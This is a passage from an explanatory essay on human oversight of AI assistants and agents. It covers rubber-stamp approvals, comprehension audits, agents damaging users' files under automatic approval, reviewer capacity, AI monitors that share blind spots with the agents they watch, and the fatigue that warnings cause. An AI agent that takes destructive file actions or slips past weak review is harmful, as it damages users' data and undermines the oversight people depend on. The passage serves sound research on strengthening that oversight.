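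It also suggests rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. A long run is a reasonable trigger for an audit but poor evidence of carelessness. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error will still approve 50 in a row about 60% of the time. Rotation helps only if newcomers are warier than the people they replace, and Jones and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they are.

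A more demanding idea is to test whether people understand the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or software and question the people responsible, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The meeting might last 90 minutes, with too little notice for the team to cram, and the team couldn't use AI to produce answers. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could.

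If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The auditors would also need to spend months inside the company to know what to ask.

Having people explain their work is only a proposal, and its effect on errors is unknown. Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more when they know they may have to explain their work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did check more. Money also improved accuracy in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz. But people who understand their work can still miss errors. For example, an analyst could explain how operating income differs from net income and still miss a figure from the wrong year.

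### Giving people fewer decisions

Trust seems to erode checking, but some of that checking may never have been realistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and problems with human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, it might show a command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files.

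*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against software that uses past approvals to decide which actions to allow in future, because people may have given those approvals out of habit or fatigue. Such software would turn a lapse in attention into permanent permission, creating a version of the loop even if the user's trust never changed.

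A reviewer who sees fewer cases may catch more errors in total. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using models of a reviewer who tires, though it didn't test people. The catch rates from Anthropic's planted-command experiment roughly illustrate the effect. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. If a filter sends a reviewer 500 actions a day, including all ten, and she catches 5% of the dangerous ones, she stops one every two days. If the filter sends her only 20 actions and she catches 17% of the dangerous ones, she stops at least as many, provided at least three of the ten are among the 20.

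People may also pay more attention to larger decisions, which would fit with Claude Code users rejecting plans more readily than prompts. But reviewing a plan doesn't guarantee that people will catch its faults. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people judged the faulty plans less accurately than the sound ones.

The analyst could sensibly have a program compare routine figures with the filings while she checks the few that support a brief's conclusions. Automated checks can be much better than people at this kind of work, as the one in Anthropic's experiment was. But she risks transferring her trust from the assistant to the checker.

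In the model of the loop, an automated check has the same effect as a better assistant, because fewer errors reach the analyst. The table shows the outcome when the assistant makes an error in 10% of drafts and the analyst starts out wary.

| Errors the automated check catches | Drafts with an error that reach her | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.94% |
| 50% | 5% | 1.1% |
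| 70% | 3% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

When a user has been reviewing drafts herself, adding a check that catches 70% of errors leaves about three times as many errors in the finished work, because she eventually stops reviewing. The check has to catch more than about 91% of errors before the finished work has fewer than it did without one. A weaker check still saves her time, and it reduces errors for anyone who wasn't reviewing drafts. For that person, the 70% check cuts the share of drafts with an error from 10% to 3%.

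The table may be too optimistic, because the errors that get past the check could be the hardest to see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A simple program that reads numbers from a filing is less likely than a second language model to misread a column the same way the assistant does.

At AI companies, automated checks already do nearly all of this work. The same report cites Anthropic figures showing that monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review. Because people review so few records, how the company selects them matters a great deal. Reviewers who see only flagged records can't find out what the monitors miss.

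A small random sample that bypasses the checker would address this. The analyst could spend 75 minutes a week opening the filings for 25 figures chosen at random from those the checker had passed, regardless of how much she trusts it. As with the trusting strategy in Han and colleagues' simulations, a clean record wouldn't reduce the number of checks. The sample still depends on her reading the filings carefully, so it would be worth planting an occasional error among the 25.

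### Whether warnings backfire or wear off

Warnings are often criticized for making people reject good and bad advice alike, as happened when Li, Yang and colleagues told people that an AI was overconfident. But in the language-model experiment in *Adjust for Trust*, adaptive explanations helped people with very high or low trust tell the two apart. These people took right advice more often than wrong advice by about 17 percentage points without the explanations and by 32 points with them.

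The objection that warnings make people doubt correct answers is also less serious when people can check those answers. Someone who doubts a right answer to a hard medical question may replace it with a wrong one. If the analyst doubts a correct figure, she spends three minutes checking it against the filing and keeps it. Warnings are therefore safer when they come with an easy way to check the answer.

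It is unclear whether warnings wear off, because none of these experiments with AI users repeated a warning for weeks. The nearest evidence comes from *Adjust for Trust*, where reasons to doubt the AI helped less when they appeared on every question. With the overconfident AI, highly trusting people who always saw these reasons did worse than people who never saw any. The researchers suspect that people stop examining reasons that are always there. *Who Does What?* mentions alert fatigue among physicians, and Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel without paying more attention to the road. However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a study in which simple, permanent disclaimers worked.

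A warning probably loses its effect faster when it is rarely right. If the assistant puts "please verify" beside all 100 figures, the analyst will find 96 of them correct and reasonably learn to ignore the warning. If it marks only ten figures and three of them are wrong, she has a good reason to keep checking the marked figures against the filings.
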